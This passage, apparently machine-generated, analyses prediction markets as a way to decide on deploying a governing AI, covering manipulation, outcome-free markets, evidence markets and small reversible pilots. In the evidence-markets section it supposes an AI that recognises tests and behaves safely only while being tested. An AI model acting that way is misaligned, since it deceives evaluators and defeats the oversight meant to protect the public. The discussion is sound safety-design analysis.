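These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the experiment began. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% for the others. A market on who should govern the world would attract far more traders and money than any of these, so a crude attempt to move it might fail quickly.

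Markets seemed to resist manipulation better when traders could find an independent estimate. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, traders reversed 47% of the price change within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although the difference was only weakly significant. This may be because, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who are unsure learn partly from the price, so a false price changes what they believe. Traders judging a governing AI would have little information besides the price.

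Refunds make manipulation even cheaper. Suppose the AI contract trades at 60 cents and the contract on a world without the AI trades at 64. The AI's developer could sell the second contract until its price fell to 59. If officials then deployed the AI, the organisers would refund every bet on the world without it, including the developer's. Honest traders who had bought that contract to correct its price would also get refunds, so they would earn nothing for doing so. An opponent of the AI could push down the price of the AI contract in the same way, and would lose no money if officials then decided against deployment.

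### Markets that settle without an outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that needs no outcome at all. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market ends. The last few people get a flat fee. The organisers pay everyone else according to how much their forecast improved on the one before it, judged against the final forecast. If the final forecast is $r$, a person who changed the forecast from $q'$ to $q$ receives an amount proportional to

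$$r \ln\frac{q}{q'} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}$$

Suppose the organisers pay $100 times this amount and the market ends at 70%. Someone who raised the forecast from 50% to 60% gains about $6, and someone who lowered it from 50% to 40% loses about $10.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and also has some private information, so the final forecast can be used in place of the truth. A forecaster could lie to mislead later ones, but the lie has little effect on the final forecast if enough of them have information of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

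This would avoid several difficulties in evaluating a governing AI. The organisers could pay traders within weeks, without deploying the AI or waiting to see whether anyone survived. They could also ask traders directly about the AI's effect, since they would not need to observe that effect.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must be rational, indifferent to risk, and start from the same prior beliefs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that shared prior beliefs are necessary for such a market to be truthful. Each person's information must also be independent of everyone else's given the truth, and neither too weak nor too strong. Even then, honesty is one equilibrium among others. For example, people could all repeat the same forecast whatever they knew, although they would then earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues left real-world tests to future work, and they warn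 that the chances of rare, extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

People disagree about AI government from the start, and many of them have read the same few arguments. If those arguments contain a mistake, the final forecaster has probably made it too. The market will then reward everyone who moved the forecast towards that mistake, and no later event will correct them. Such a market can give a good and useful summary of informed opinion, but it can't show whether that opinion is right.

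*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) aims to settle bets using evidence that outsiders can inspect. Traders can submit evidence along with their bets, and the organisers pay more for it when the market is more uncertain. In the running example, people bet on which of several language models is best at a task, and the evidence is test questions with answers. Once enough questions have come in, a lottery picks the winner, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly.

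The lottery limits how much anyone can gain by withholding evidence. Suppose one trader has 5% of all the questions, and two models answer 80% and 60% of them correctly. With one setting of the lottery, withholding questions can change each model's chance of winning by at most five percentage points, but the better model wins only about 60% of the time. A sharper setting raises that to 98%, but it also raises the limit on the effect of withholding to 50 percentage points. Organisers can still examine the questions directly, so they need not rely on the lottery's result.

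The guarantee covers withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose an AI judge to keep out false or irrelevant submissions, and traders can challenge its decisions by staking money. They accept that this judge is a central point of failure, but expect it to make fewer errors as language models improve.

A prediction market on a governing AI could work as a bounty for finding faults. An engineer who knew of a situation in which the AI behaved dangerously could submit it and get paid before deployment. But all the evidence would come from tests, and an AI that could recognise them might behave safely only while being tested. The market could then collect a large amount of honestly reported but misleading evidence. The organisers would also need a judge that did not share the AI's faults, which might be difficult to find if the judge and the AI came from the same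 few laboratories.

### Betting on small steps

Most of these difficulties become manageable when the decision is small and reversible, and somebody else measures the result soon. Suppose 200 towns are willing to let an AI run their buses for six months, and independent auditors will count the late buses. Officials could open a pair of markets for each town and guarantee every town at least a 10% chance of each option, whatever the market prices, so they would multiply payments by at most ten. If the AI ran the buses badly, a lottery that gave it about 20 towns would cause some missed appointments, and those towns could go back to their old timetables.

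The lottery would be credible because officials could accept an unfavorable result. If officials settled contracts only in towns where the lottery had made the choice, it would also remove the bias from news and moods. Traders would be paid within a year, and researchers could compare hundreds of prices with the auditors' counts. If traders had consistently overestimated the AI, officials would know to distrust the traders' forecasts for the next towns.

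Ordinary prediction markets, which aren't used to make decisions, could help with other parts of a rollout. Traders could bet on whether auditors will find a serious fault in the next three months, or whether a second laboratory will reproduce a safety result. People could check the answers whether or not anyone expands the AI's authority. If the company allowed its employees to trade, those with private doubts could also express them without putting their names to a complaint.

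Officials could pause the rollout and inspect the policy when the price of a contract betting on a fault suddenly rises. Someone might push the price up just to cause a delay, but if the inspectors found nothing, the rollout would resume a few weeks late. Officials should not take a low price as a reason to skip the inspection, since the price may be low only because traders expect one.
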